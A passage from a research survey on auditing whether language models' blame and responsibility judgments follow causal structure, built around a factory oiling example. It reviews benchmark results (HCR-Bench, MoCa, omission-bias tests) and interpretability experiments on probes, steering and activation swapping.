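The graph is the same for both machines, so the auditor can't use it to predict a change in the rating, but can use it to spot an unexpected arrow, such as one from Janet's lapse to Kate's decision. The what-if answers determine Kate's degree of responsibility, which is higher if her oil alone would have been enough than if the machine needed oil from both women. A rating of 8 out of 10 needn't mean a degree of 0.8, so the auditor should expect only that the rating will be higher where the calculated degree is higher.

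The table gives invented results for four systems.

| System | Would Kate's oil alone have saved it? (one can → two cans) | Rating of Kate (one can → two cans) | Rating when only the window changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes → no | 8 → 4 | 8 → 8 |
| Q | yes → no | 6 → 6 | 6 → 6 |
| R | yes → yes | 8 → 8 | 8 → 8 |
| S | yes → no | 8 → 4 | 8 → 5 |

P's ratings follow from its causal answers. Q correctly describes how the machine works, but its ratings don't depend on this and may reflect only Kate's duties. R's ratings fit its causal answers, but those answers leave out the effect of the second can. S's ratings change almost as much with the windows as with the oil, so the drop from 8 to 4 is weak evidence that they follow the causal structure.

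The same stories can test judgments of harm if the auditor states a baseline. If the baseline is that Kate oils the machine, her omission deprived the owner of a working machine in the one-can story but made no difference to the owner in the two-can story. The auditor can also vary the repair bill, which should change the harm rating but not the what-if answers.

### Which details count, and how much?

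Psychologists have written many stories that differ in one or two details, and Nie and colleagues collected 144 about causes and 62 about whether a harmful act is morally permissible. Experts labelled the causal stories for six factors: whether the outcome needed all the events or only one of them, whether the agent knew what might follow, whether the norm was a rule or a statistical regularity, whether the event was abnormal, whether the agent acted or failed to act, and when the event happened. The moral stories have five factors: whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, whether the agent used personal force, who benefited, and whether the agent intervened on the source of the danger or on its victim.

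The estimated weight of a factor is the average probability of a "yes" in stories that have some feature minus the average in stories that don't. The 25-point effect of abnormality on people's causal judgments is one such weight. Comparing these weights for people and models reveals differences that an overall score would hide.

| Factor | People | Models in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal event | more often called a cause | much stronger effect in one GPT-3.5 model, none in the smallest models |
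| Type of norm | breaking a rule counts for more | GPT-4 similar, ChatGPT gave more weight to statistical norms |
| Harm would have happened anyway | more permissible | much more permissible for GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude 1 |
| Harm as a side effect | more permissible than harm as a means | no clear effect in any model |
| Who benefits | more accepting when the agent benefits too | GPT-4 and ChatGPT more accepting when only others benefit |

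The result for inevitable harm is the most relevant to an audit, because whether harm was inevitable depends on what would have happened otherwise. But the weights come from comparing groups of stories that may differ in other ways. Comparing only matched versions of the same story would avoid this problem.

The models' overall agreement with people was low. Nie and colleagues sorted answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", using "ambiguous" for stories on which people split roughly evenly. GPT-4 did best, matching people on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have matched people on 46.8% of the moral stories.

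GPT-4's disagreements don't seem to come from misreading. When it explained ten of its mistakes on causal stories and ten on moral ones, it never got the facts of the story wrong. Two GPT-3.5 models' causal judgments also varied less than their moral ones across assigned personas, such as a liberal activist. Agreement on causes varied by about 6 points between the best and worst personas, compared with 19 points on permissibility.

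### Giving the model a theory

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models do better with a theory of how people judge causes. Their benchmark, HCR-Bench, starts from 133 stories with answers based on human experiments. They added 30 by asking about a different event in an existing story, and had GPT-4o rewrite the stories in new settings to reach 1,093 cases. For each event, the annotations record whether it was necessary, whether it was sufficient, whether it was an actual cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, whether it broke a norm, and whether someone intended it.

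The HCR-Reasoner method has a model extract the events and work out these facts. Fixed rules then combine the facts into a verdict. In version (a), Kate's omission is an actual cause but not sufficient, since Janet could still have oiled the machine. The rules count such an event as "the" cause if it broke a norm or was intentional. Kate had noticed the problem and left the machine alone, so her omission counts as the cause. In version (b), each omission is sufficient and neither is necessary, so the rules decide by timing. The paper's text favours the earlier omission, Janet's, but its printed algorithm favours the later one, Kate's.

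The table shows accuracy when the model answers directly, when it works out the causal facts before answering, and when the rules produce the answer.

| Model | Direct answer | With causal facts | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

Always answering "yes" would score 53.8%. Four people averaged only 65.75% on a sample of 100 cases, partly because the answer key reduces even a 51–49 split to a yes or no. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did worse than GPT-4 without the rules. The newest models in the study date from early 2025.

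Working out the causal facts made little difference to these four models, and most of the gain came from the rules. So the models could often describe a case well enough for a fixed rule to use, but they didn't combine the facts the same way in their own verdicts. An auditor should worry about this gap when a system gives good what-if answers.

However, part of this gain comes from how the benchmark was made. Zhang and colleagues checked every rewritten case by applying the same rules to its annotations, and all the answers matched, so any model that had the rules and got the facts right would score 100% on those cases. The method also raised GPT-4's score from 62.5% to 74.6% on the original causal stories, where the answers came from people. This is better evidence, but the researchers may have had those stories in mind when they wrote the rules.

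### Seeing causes everywhere

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, put 142 of the MoCa causal stories to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model. They asked it to predict what most people would say, or to answer "ambiguous" if people would split roughly evenly. It was right 45% of the time, but its mistakes were very uneven:

| What people said | Stories | Gemini's errors |
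|---|---|---|
| Yes, it was a cause | 48 | 10 |
| No, it was not | 49 | 24 |
| Ambiguous | 45 | 44 |

Gemini scored low mostly because it failed to predict disagreement. On the other 97 stories, it was right 65% of the time, and it was much more likely to call something a cause when people did not than to miss a cause that people identified.

In one of these stories, a computer deletes some emails if two people log in at once. Company policy allows Alice, but not Zoe, to log in during the morning. Both log in at 9 a.m. and the emails are deleted. People tend to say that Zoe caused this and Alice didn't, but Gemini answered that Alice did. Its answer is correct on the but-for test, since the emails would not have been deleted if Alice hadn't logged in. Kazemi and colleagues count it as an error because the task was to predict people's answers.

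A right answer can be just as hard to interpret. In another story, a motion detector goes off if at least one person enters a room, and Billy and Suzy enter at the same time. Of 25 people, 15 said that Billy caused it to go off. Gemini correctly answered "ambiguous", but its explanation was that the detector would have gone off without Billy. That explanation applies the but-for test and doesn't address whether people would disagree.

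Another part of the benchmark has questions with definite answers about whether an event was necessary or sufficient for an outcome. Gemini correctly answered 24 of the 30 questions about necessity and 17 of the 28 about sufficiency. Kazemi and colleagues had to change six of the source's answers before using these questions. One original answer was that a neighbour's failure to water her flowers was not necessary for them to die in hot weather. That answer relied on a hidden causal assumption, because hot weather was not part of the story.

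Longer reasoning didn't help much. On both parts together, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini each scored 54%.

### Verdicts that change with the telling

An auditor can detect the effect of a second can of oil only if verdicts stay fairly steady when nothing relevant changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the posts before and after various changes.

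| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark that casts blame or defends the narrator | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider the effect of trivial edits to be within the models' normal inconsistency, because three runs on the same unedited post disagreed in 8.3% of cases. But when three runs disagree, usually only one departs from the majority, so a fairer baseline is the roughly 3% of individual verdicts that depart from it. Trivial edits therefore probably had a small effect of their own.

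The change in point of view had a much larger effect, although it was meant to keep the events the same. It also removed the forum's vocabulary and might change how reliable the narrator seems, so not every changed verdict is a mistake. The 55% figure is uncertain because another model had to convert free-form advice into verdicts, and two people who did the same for a sample agreed on only 66% of the answers.

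Because explaining first can affect a rating, an auditor who asks for the graph and the what-if answers before the rating, all in the same conversation, may change the rating. Separate conversations avoid this but can't show whether the system would apply its causal answers if they were included in the conversation, so running both versions is worthwhile.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter the models' judgments.

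Adding irrelevant text can have a larger effect, at least on small models. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) collects 60 short texts and pictures with no moral bearing on the cases, such as a description of a foul smell or a photograph of garbage. Placing unpleasant texts in the prompt made Gemma 3 4B about 48 percentage points more likely to judge someone else's everyday behaviour wrong. GPT-4.1 generally shifted less than the small models.

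Their neutral texts are a useful control. In clear-cut dilemmas, one small Llama model was 30 points less likely to choose the moral option with unpleasant texts than with no added text. But no model was more than 9 points less likely to choose it with unpleasant texts than with neutral ones, so most of Llama's drop came from having any extra text. An auditor who adds a sentence about a second oil point should likewise compare its effect with that of an equally long sentence about something else.

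Irrelevance can also be hard to judge. In one case, the distractor described a messy roommate, and a model reasoned that the experience might have put the person in a bad mood. Shaw and colleagues accept that moral irrelevance depends on context.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added details that could matter morally. In one dilemma, where the only way to save some hostages is to kill a gang leader, they spelled out the lives saved, described the hostages' terror, or made the hostages the agent's own family. Across 22 models, such changes typically made breaking the moral rule 5 to 15 points more likely. Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models, while the 132 people surveyed responded most to family ties.

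A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily change its judgments as people did when the dilemmas were altered. One model based on Mistral 7B matched people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its judgments shifted more like people's than those of several models with higher agreement. An auditor should therefore measure how a system's verdicts change between matched stories, because agreement on single stories doesn't reliably predict those changes.

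### Do models prefer inaction?

Both women in the factory failed to act, so a system that treats omissions leniently may excuse them regardless of what the machine needs. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a dilemma set a moral rule against a better outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Cheung and colleagues repeated this finding with 490 people. They also found that every model except GPT-4o was biased towards answering "no", even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant.

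Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of 218 matched pairs in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will kill it to end its suffering if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver stops him. A driver who thinks the deer should die ought to answer "yes" to asking and "no" to stopping. The study counts answering "no" to both as omission bias, because the driver does nothing each time even though the friend kills the deer only in the second version.

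| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |

The larger model in each family showed less omission bias, and Gemini's main inconsistency was a preference for acting. Lee and colleagues selected cases on which models playing different kinds of philosopher disagreed, so the rates would be lower on ordinary dilemmas. The eight models averaged about 30% on the selected cases and 17% on samples from the whole pool.

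Inaction is always the "no" answer in this test, so the test can't distinguish a preference for doing nothing from the tendency to say "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. Asking "will you let your friend go ahead?" in some trials would separate the two.

These studies also ask what someone should do rather than who was to blame afterwards. An auditor could write a version of the factory case in which an automatic pump is about to oil the machine and Kate switches it off. The machine breaks as it did in version (a), but now because of an action rather than an omission. If the system assigns her more blame for switching off the pump, that may reflect an omission bias or a defensible view about interference. If its what-if answers also change, it has modeled the machine incorrectly.

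### The same habit, different illnesses

Models respond to some changes in a case roughly as a causal account predicts. In August 2026, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce gave 12 models stories about two patients who need the same kidney (*The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, 2026). Patient A has no unhealthy habits, while Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly. The models rated how responsible Patient B was for the habit, the disease and being denied the kidney.

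Both models and people gave lower ratings when Patient B stopped the habit after the diagnosis than when he continued. The ratings fell mainly for the disease and the lost kidney, and much less for the habit. The type of habit made little difference. The models were evidently doing more than reacting to the mention of drugs or alcohol.

However, this is weak evidence that the models were following causes. Patient B already had the disease when it was diagnosed, so stopping afterwards might slow the damage but couldn't change what had caused the disease. The lower rating for the disease looks more like credit for good behaviour. People give that credit too, so a model could agree with them here and still depart from the causal facts.

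The comparison between illnesses is better evidence. Hosseini and colleagues also wrote stories about smokers with lung cancer and smokers who needed a hip replacement. In the stories, smoking contributes to kidney disease and lung cancer, but not to the hip condition, though it makes recovery from surgery harder. The models still held the hip patients responsible for smoking, but rated them much less responsible for the disease. We would expect this if the rating depends on whether smoking caused the illness. However, the illnesses also differ in severity, so a closer test would keep one illness and change only whether smoking contributed to it.

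The models' ratings also fell sharply when the patient couldn't have known the risk, but barely changed when the patient didn't know it and could easily have found out. People's ratings hardly varied with knowledge. The models' pattern is close to Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which is calculated from what the patient should have believed. But the models also lowered their ratings of responsibility for the kidney failure itself, and under Chockler and Halpern's definition, responsibility shouldn't depend on what anyone knew.

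Models and people differed most over who should get the kidney. Among people, 67.6% gave it to Patient A. Models did so in 9.4% of cases when they reasoned at length and in 24.7% when they didn't. They mostly picked the recipient at random instead, and their stated reason was that deciding based on the habit would be unfair. An auditor who looked only at these choices might conclude that the models judged Patient B blameless.

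### Which standard should a judgment meet?

These studies use "agreement" in more than one sense, and the same answer can meet one standard and fail another. When Gemini said that Alice caused the emails to disappear, its answer differed from people's but matched the but-for test. It was also consistent with Gemini's own statement that the emails disappear only if both women log in. The table shows where these studies apply each standard.

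| Agreement with | Causes | Blame or responsibility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Nie and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Kazemi and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues | only whether a harmful act is permissible, in Nie and colleagues |
| A formal definition | Zhang and colleagues, Kazemi and colleagues | none of these studies | none of these studies |
| The model's own causal answers | indirectly, in Zhang and colleagues | none of these studies | none of these studies |

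Agreement with people is the easiest standard to apply, but a poor one if Alicke is right that blame distorts people's causal judgments. To measure agreement with a formal definition, the auditor must choose one, and the 2001 and 2015 definitions give different results for version (b). Comparing the system's ratings with its own causal answers also requires a definition to connect them. This comparison tests coherence directly, and R passes it in the invented table despite being wrong about the machine.

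These studies cover harm less well than blame. None of them asks a model how much worse off someone is than under a stated default and checks the answer against a formula. The permissibility stories come closest, because GPT-4 judged harm more permissible when it would have happened anyway. But permissibility also depends on intentions and on who benefits, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 judged the victim's loss to be smaller.

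### Two ways to read the results

On a favourable reading, language models use a causal model of the case, and other considerations then alter the verdict, as they do for people. The results for the hip patients and for inevitable harm support this, as do GPT-4's accurate accounts of the stories it misjudged. A judge can understand a case and still be swayed by how someone tells it, so the instability is not a serious objection. A change of 5 or 10 points from irrelevant details would also not hide a large effect of causal structure.

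On a sceptical reading, the models have learned which phrases usually go with more or less blame. "Unrelated to the illness" and "could not have known" usually appear when someone is not to blame, so a model could lower its blame rating without working out what would have happened otherwise. This would explain why verdicts depend so much on point of view and the form of the question, and why asking models for the causal facts improved their verdicts on HCR-Bench so little.

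Most of the evidence fits both readings, because the stories generally state the important causal fact in words that also suggest the verdict. An auditor can leave those words out and make the system calculate the fact. The story could say that the machine needs 500 millilitres of oil and that each woman's can holds 500. The auditor would then change only the size of the cans, to 250, a number that doesn't itself suggest an excuse. If Kate's rating falls with the smaller cans, but not when the machine also needs only 250 millilitres, the system has probably worked out that her oil alone would not have been enough.

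## What inside a language model drives its responsibility judgments?

If Kate's rating falls when her oil can is smaller, the can's size could be affecting the rating in more than one way. The network might represent whether the machine would have broken anyway and base the rating on that, or the smaller can might only make Kate seem less capable. To tell which, researchers have to edit what the network represents and see whether the rating changes. They have begun to do this for judgments of blame, but they have mostly edited representations of facts about the person, such as intentions and duties, rather than of what caused the outcome.

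### Five factors behind a judgment

Zhaoxin Yu and colleagues published the most detailed study, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, in October 2026. Its benchmark has 7,639 questions in English and Chinese, some about stories modelled on classic psychological examples and others about disputes from Reddit. Each question asks how much responsibility or blame one person should bear for a bad outcome, and the possible answers are "no", "low", "medium" and "high".

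In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings, A and B. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside A, but the platoon leader and the soldier who will carry out the strike do. The platoon leader orders a strike on A, the soldier carries it out, and it injures the workers. The model has to judge each of the three people separately.

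Two psychology experts supplied the correct answers. Yu and colleagues dropped the 1,161 questions on which the experts disagreed, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of the hardest cases. Of the 32 models tested, Grok-4.3 did best, with an average accuracy of 58%. Always answering "high" would be right on 43% of the responsibility questions and 32% of the blame questions. Grok's average rank correlation was 0.627, where 1 means the model ranked the people in a story exactly as the experts did and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

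The theories of blame that the study draws on suggest five factors that should raise a person's responsibility:

- **Intention:** the person performed the act deliberately, whether or not they wanted its result.
- **Voluntariness:** the person acted freely, not under orders or pressure.
- **Foreknowledge:** the person knew what might happen or should have foreseen it.
- **Controllability:** the person had the practical means to prevent the outcome.
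- **Obligation:** the person had a duty to prevent it.

The soldier in the artillery story, for example, has foreknowledge but acts under orders.

### Reading the factors and pushing on them

Yu and colleagues looked for these factors in five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model reasoned in writing before answering. For each factor, the researchers trained a linear probe on the activations from just before the model chose its answer. They tested the probes for the classic stories on a kind of event the probes hadn't been trained on, such as a military strike, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising familiar events.

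Probes for intention and obligation scored close to 90% in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for foreknowledge scored lower, especially in the two smallest models. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%. At most layers of the three larger models, the real probes also beat a classifier that used only the story's text. The probes averaged 73.8% at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and 71.1% at the answer, so they weren't just detecting what the model had written.

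The researchers then edited the activations at the point where the model chose its answer. They took the direction of each factor's probe and removed whatever it shared with the other four. They then added the remaining direction to the activations, which should make the judgment harsher, or subtracted it, which should make the judgment milder. They compared each edited answer with the model's unedited answer and with its answers after edits of the same size in a random direction and in a direction learned from shuffled labels.

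If the model had answered "medium", the question counted as a failure unless adding raised the answer and subtracting lowered it. A factor passed at a given layer only if significantly more than half the questions succeeded in all three comparisons.

| Factor | Where the edits passed |
|---|---|
| Intention | all five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% of the network's depth |
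| Obligation | the same |
| Voluntariness | every model at some middle or later layers, but not always for both judgments |
| Foreknowledge | both judgments in the Llama models, responsibility only in the Qwen models |
| Controllability | a few isolated layers, the fewest of any factor |

Five models, five factors and two kinds of judgment gave 50 settings at each depth. At 60% depth, 33 settings passed, compared with six at 20% depth and nine at the final layer. Those 33 include all 20 settings for intention and obligation, and 13 of the 30 for the other three factors.

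### Intention, or just more blame?

These edits clearly changed the models' answers, but they may not have done so by changing what the models represented about intention or duty. The results for the two smallest models, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, are a reason for doubt. With step-by-step reasoning, which this experiment used, their rankings of who deserved blame had a correlation of only 0.01 with the experts'. Yet intention and obligation passed in both models, so an edit can evidently raise the blame a model assigns even when the model is poor at judging who deserves it.

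One possible explanation is that the directions partly represent the verdict. People who act deliberately or neglect a duty usually receive more blame, so a probe for intention may also detect that the model is about to give a high rating. Removing the overlap with the other four factors doesn't remove the verdict, and the random and shuffled controls don't test for it because those directions have no particular connection with blame. Editing the activations just as the model chooses its answer makes this explanation more likely. A better control would train a probe for the verdict itself and remove its direction as well.

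Yu and colleagues also tried an earlier edit, at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote its reasoning. Some factors still moved the answer as predicted, mainly in the Llama models. This is better evidence that the factors influence the judgment, but the results varied a lot between models and layers.

For an audit of causal assumptions, the more serious gap is that the five factors don't include causation, which is part of the background of each story. The closest factor is controllability, since whether someone could have prevented an outcome depends on what would have happened if they had acted differently. Controllability passed least often, so the evidence is weakest for the factor most relevant to such an audit. This doesn't prove that the models ignore controllability, because a linear probe may be bad at finding a fact that takes several steps to work out.

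The average effect of the edits also can't show whether a model combines the factors correctly. Suppose one network adds two points to a person's rating if she had a duty to prevent the outcome, and another two if she was able to. A second network adds four points if both are true and otherwise adds nothing. If she was able to prevent the outcome in half the stories, adding the duty raises the rating by an average of two points in both networks, because the second adds four points in those stories and none in the rest. Both therefore look as if they follow the theory. But only the second fits Malle's path model, in which duty matters for an unintentional act only if the person could have done something. An auditor could tell the networks apart by measuring the edit's effect separately in stories where Kate's oil would have been enough and stories where it wouldn't.

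Combining the factors into a responsibility judgment is difficult even when the value of every factor is correct. Yu and colleagues wrote a rule based on attribution theory and gave it the annotated factors. The rule matched the experts on about 34% of the responsibility questions, which is lower than the share matched by always answering "high".

### How moral are the "moral" components?

A related study, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026), suggests that researchers can easily give a component too specific a name. It considers prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might continue with "justified" or "wrong". A component that changes the continuation could be responding to the moral content, to the fact that someone's conduct is being judged by some standard, or just to the word "morally".

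The researchers looked for such components in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They concentrated on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier words. They took pairs of phrases that differed in whether the conduct was acceptable, copied one head's output from the acceptable version to the unacceptable one, and measured how much the answer changed. In a simple test, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2 1B had a larger effect on moral prompts than on neutral ones, but so did almost everything else in the network, so the result was weak evidence about any particular head. The researchers picked the ten heads with the largest differences in each model, and from then on measured each head's share of the total effect.

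They then tested these heads on 227 new pairs, which five annotators had checked without knowing the purpose of the study.

| Kind of pair | Number | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Other norms (prudence, etiquette, taste, evidence) | 107 | greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| Descriptive | 40 | a harvest after steady rain / after severe drought |

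Each pair appeared both with and without "morally". If the heads were specific to morality, their share of the effect should be larger for moral pairs than for pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. None of the 14 sets of heads was specific to morality. The heads also did more than detect the word "morally", because without it their share of the effect was still four to five times that of ten random heads. Liga and colleagues conclude that the heads belong to a general system for evaluating things as good or bad.

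Features from sparse autoencoders did worse. In all 14 autoencoders, the supposedly moral features responded mostly to the word "morally". They were almost as active when a phrase about a harvest ended in "is morally" as they were for a real moral question, and they were nearly inactive for moral questions without the word.

A small amount of specifically moral processing remained after the controls. The models distinguished which standard a pair involved. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or exchanging the direction for moral words weakened moral judgments by 2% to 11% and weakened other judgments less or not at all. By comparison, removing the ten general heads typically weakened moral judgments by about a fifth.

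Two of the findings are relevant to the edits to intention and obligation. In every model, adding a single direction to the activations made judgments of moral conduct, other conduct and things more favourable. Without the word "morally", the heads accounted for as large a share of the effect for pairs about winning or losing a raffle as for pairs with a judgment of someone's conduct. A component that raises the blame assigned to Kate might therefore respond only to the fact that something bad happened to somebody.

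These were short phrases, though, and the models only had to choose the next word. When they had to choose between two labelled options instead, only about half the models were affected more by removing the heads than by removing any of the random sets. Nobody has shown that the same heads are involved when a model rates responsibility for an accident.

### Harm, intention and motive

Harm and intention are also hard to separate. People tend to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful but not if it is beneficial, even when the agent cared equally little about both. Psychologists call this the Knobe effect. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested for it with 80 stories. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Llama, Mistral and Gemma models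 finetuned to follow instructions all rated harmful side effects as more intentional than beneficial ones. The difference was much smaller in the same models before finetuning.

The researchers then replaced a finetuned model's activations at one layer with those of the original version on the same story. Doing this at one critical layer was enough to remove the effect. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is located in a particular set of layers. But activations at any layer also contain the results of all the layers before it, so the swap replaced those results too. And if the original model gives similar ratings to everything, the swap could remove the bias by making the finetuned model worse at distinguishing between cases.

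Motive is another fact that can affect blame. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares the motives that Gemma 4 12B represents with those it reports. In the story it uses, a doctor discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. Wu and Shi trained a probe for each motive on short texts about everyday events. They put the probe's readings on the same scale as the model's ratings, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. The table shows the results when the doctor reports the colleague within the clinic.

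| Motive | Probe's reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

People rate the doctor's malice higher than the model does. Wu and Shi find no sign that the model represents this malice but leaves it out of its rating, since the probe's reading is also low. For the two good motives, the model's rating is well above the probe's reading. Pushing the activations along the direction for a bad motive raised the model's ratings of both bad motives to the human level. However, the probes can miss things. When a sentence made the doctor and the colleague rivals for a job, the model's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03. The low reading for concern for others may also be partly due to probe error.

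Other work edits more general moral representations. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) finds one direction for whether a question asks about rules or consequences, and another for whether the act is acceptable. Pushing along the rules-or-consequences direction changed a 7-billion-parameter model's judgments more than twice as much as pushing in two random directions. But on 32 newly worded questions, the probe identified the type of question only 59% of the time, while a simple keyword search did so 75% of the time. The direction may therefore reflect a question's wording more than any processing of an act's consequences. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models along directions for broad moral themes, and Sauter and Schirmer steer how strongly a model responds to added context. Both methods could be useful for controlling a model, but neither edits its representation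 of what caused an outcome.

### Swapping the answer to "would it have happened anyway?"

None of these experiments changes a model's representation of whether the outcome would have happened anyway, but an interchange intervention could. Suppose an auditor writes four stories in which Janet forgets to oil the machine. Kate notices and knows how much oil it needs, but deliberately leaves it alone. The machine then breaks, with the same damage each time. The stories differ only in whether Kate's oil would have been enough and whether oiling the machine is also part of her job. The table gives invented ratings of Kate's responsibility from 0 to 10.

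| | Her oil would have been enough | The machine would have broken anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Not her job | 5 | 2 |
| Her job | 9 | 7 |

The test would go as follows:

1. Find activations that seem to represent whether the machine would have broken anyway. The stories used for this should give different reasons, such as a small can, the wrong oil or a cracked bearing. The auditor should keep some of these reasons for testing the alignment.
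2. Take as the base the story in which Kate's oil would have been enough and oiling wasn't her job, which has a rating of 5. Take as the source the story in which the machine would have broken anyway and oiling was her job, which has a rating of 7.
3. Copy the chosen activations from the source into the base, well before the layer where the model settles on its answer, and read the new rating.
4. Make the same swap again, but ask whether the machine would have broken anyway, how serious the damage was, and whether Kate left the machine alone on purpose.

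Each possible rating would have a different explanation:

| New rating | What the swapped activations probably hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | whether the machine would have broken anyway |
| 5 | nothing that the rating depends on |
| 7 | the source story's rating, or both of the facts that differ |
| 9 | whose job it was |

The source story needs the higher duty to avoid the problem with the edits to intention and obligation. If the two stories differed only in whether Kate's oil would have been enough, copying the verdict would lower the rating to 2, just as copying the causal fact would. With the higher duty, copying the verdict should raise the rating, while copying the causal fact should still lower it.

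If the new rating is 2, the answer about whether the machine would have broken anyway should also change from "no" to "yes", and the other two answers should stay the same. A change in the answer about damage would suggest that the swap had moved a general sense of good and bad, like the direction that Liga and colleagues found. The auditor also has to check the answer about intention, even though the stories describe the same intention, because the Knobe effect suggests that a model's judgment of harm can alter its judgment of intention. Swapping activations between two stories that differ only in why the machine would have broken anyway should have no effect.

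*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar design, though not about blame. It took 42 causal questions that Qwen2.5 7B got wrong, where the right answer went against common sense, and replaced the activations at the last word with those from questions the model got right. Nearly all the pairs had the same type of causal graph. Scrambling the activations as a control still corrected 31% of the answers, because the damaged network tended to say "yes". The swap also replaced everything at that position in the last layer, so it could have carried over the answer itself. An auditor testing responsibility ratings would need to replace fewer activations, do so at an earlier layer, and include a similar control.

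A rating that stays at 5 would be the hardest result to interpret. The network might recompute the causal fact in later layers from the volumes of oil in the story, or it might not compute it until asked. Repeating the what-if question after the swap helps distinguish a failed swap from a rating that doesn't depend on the causal fact. If the answer is still "no", the swap probably failed. If it has changed to "yes" but the rating is still 5, the model probably resembles system Q in the earlier invented example, which answered correctly that Kate's oil would not have saved the machine but assigned her just as much blame.
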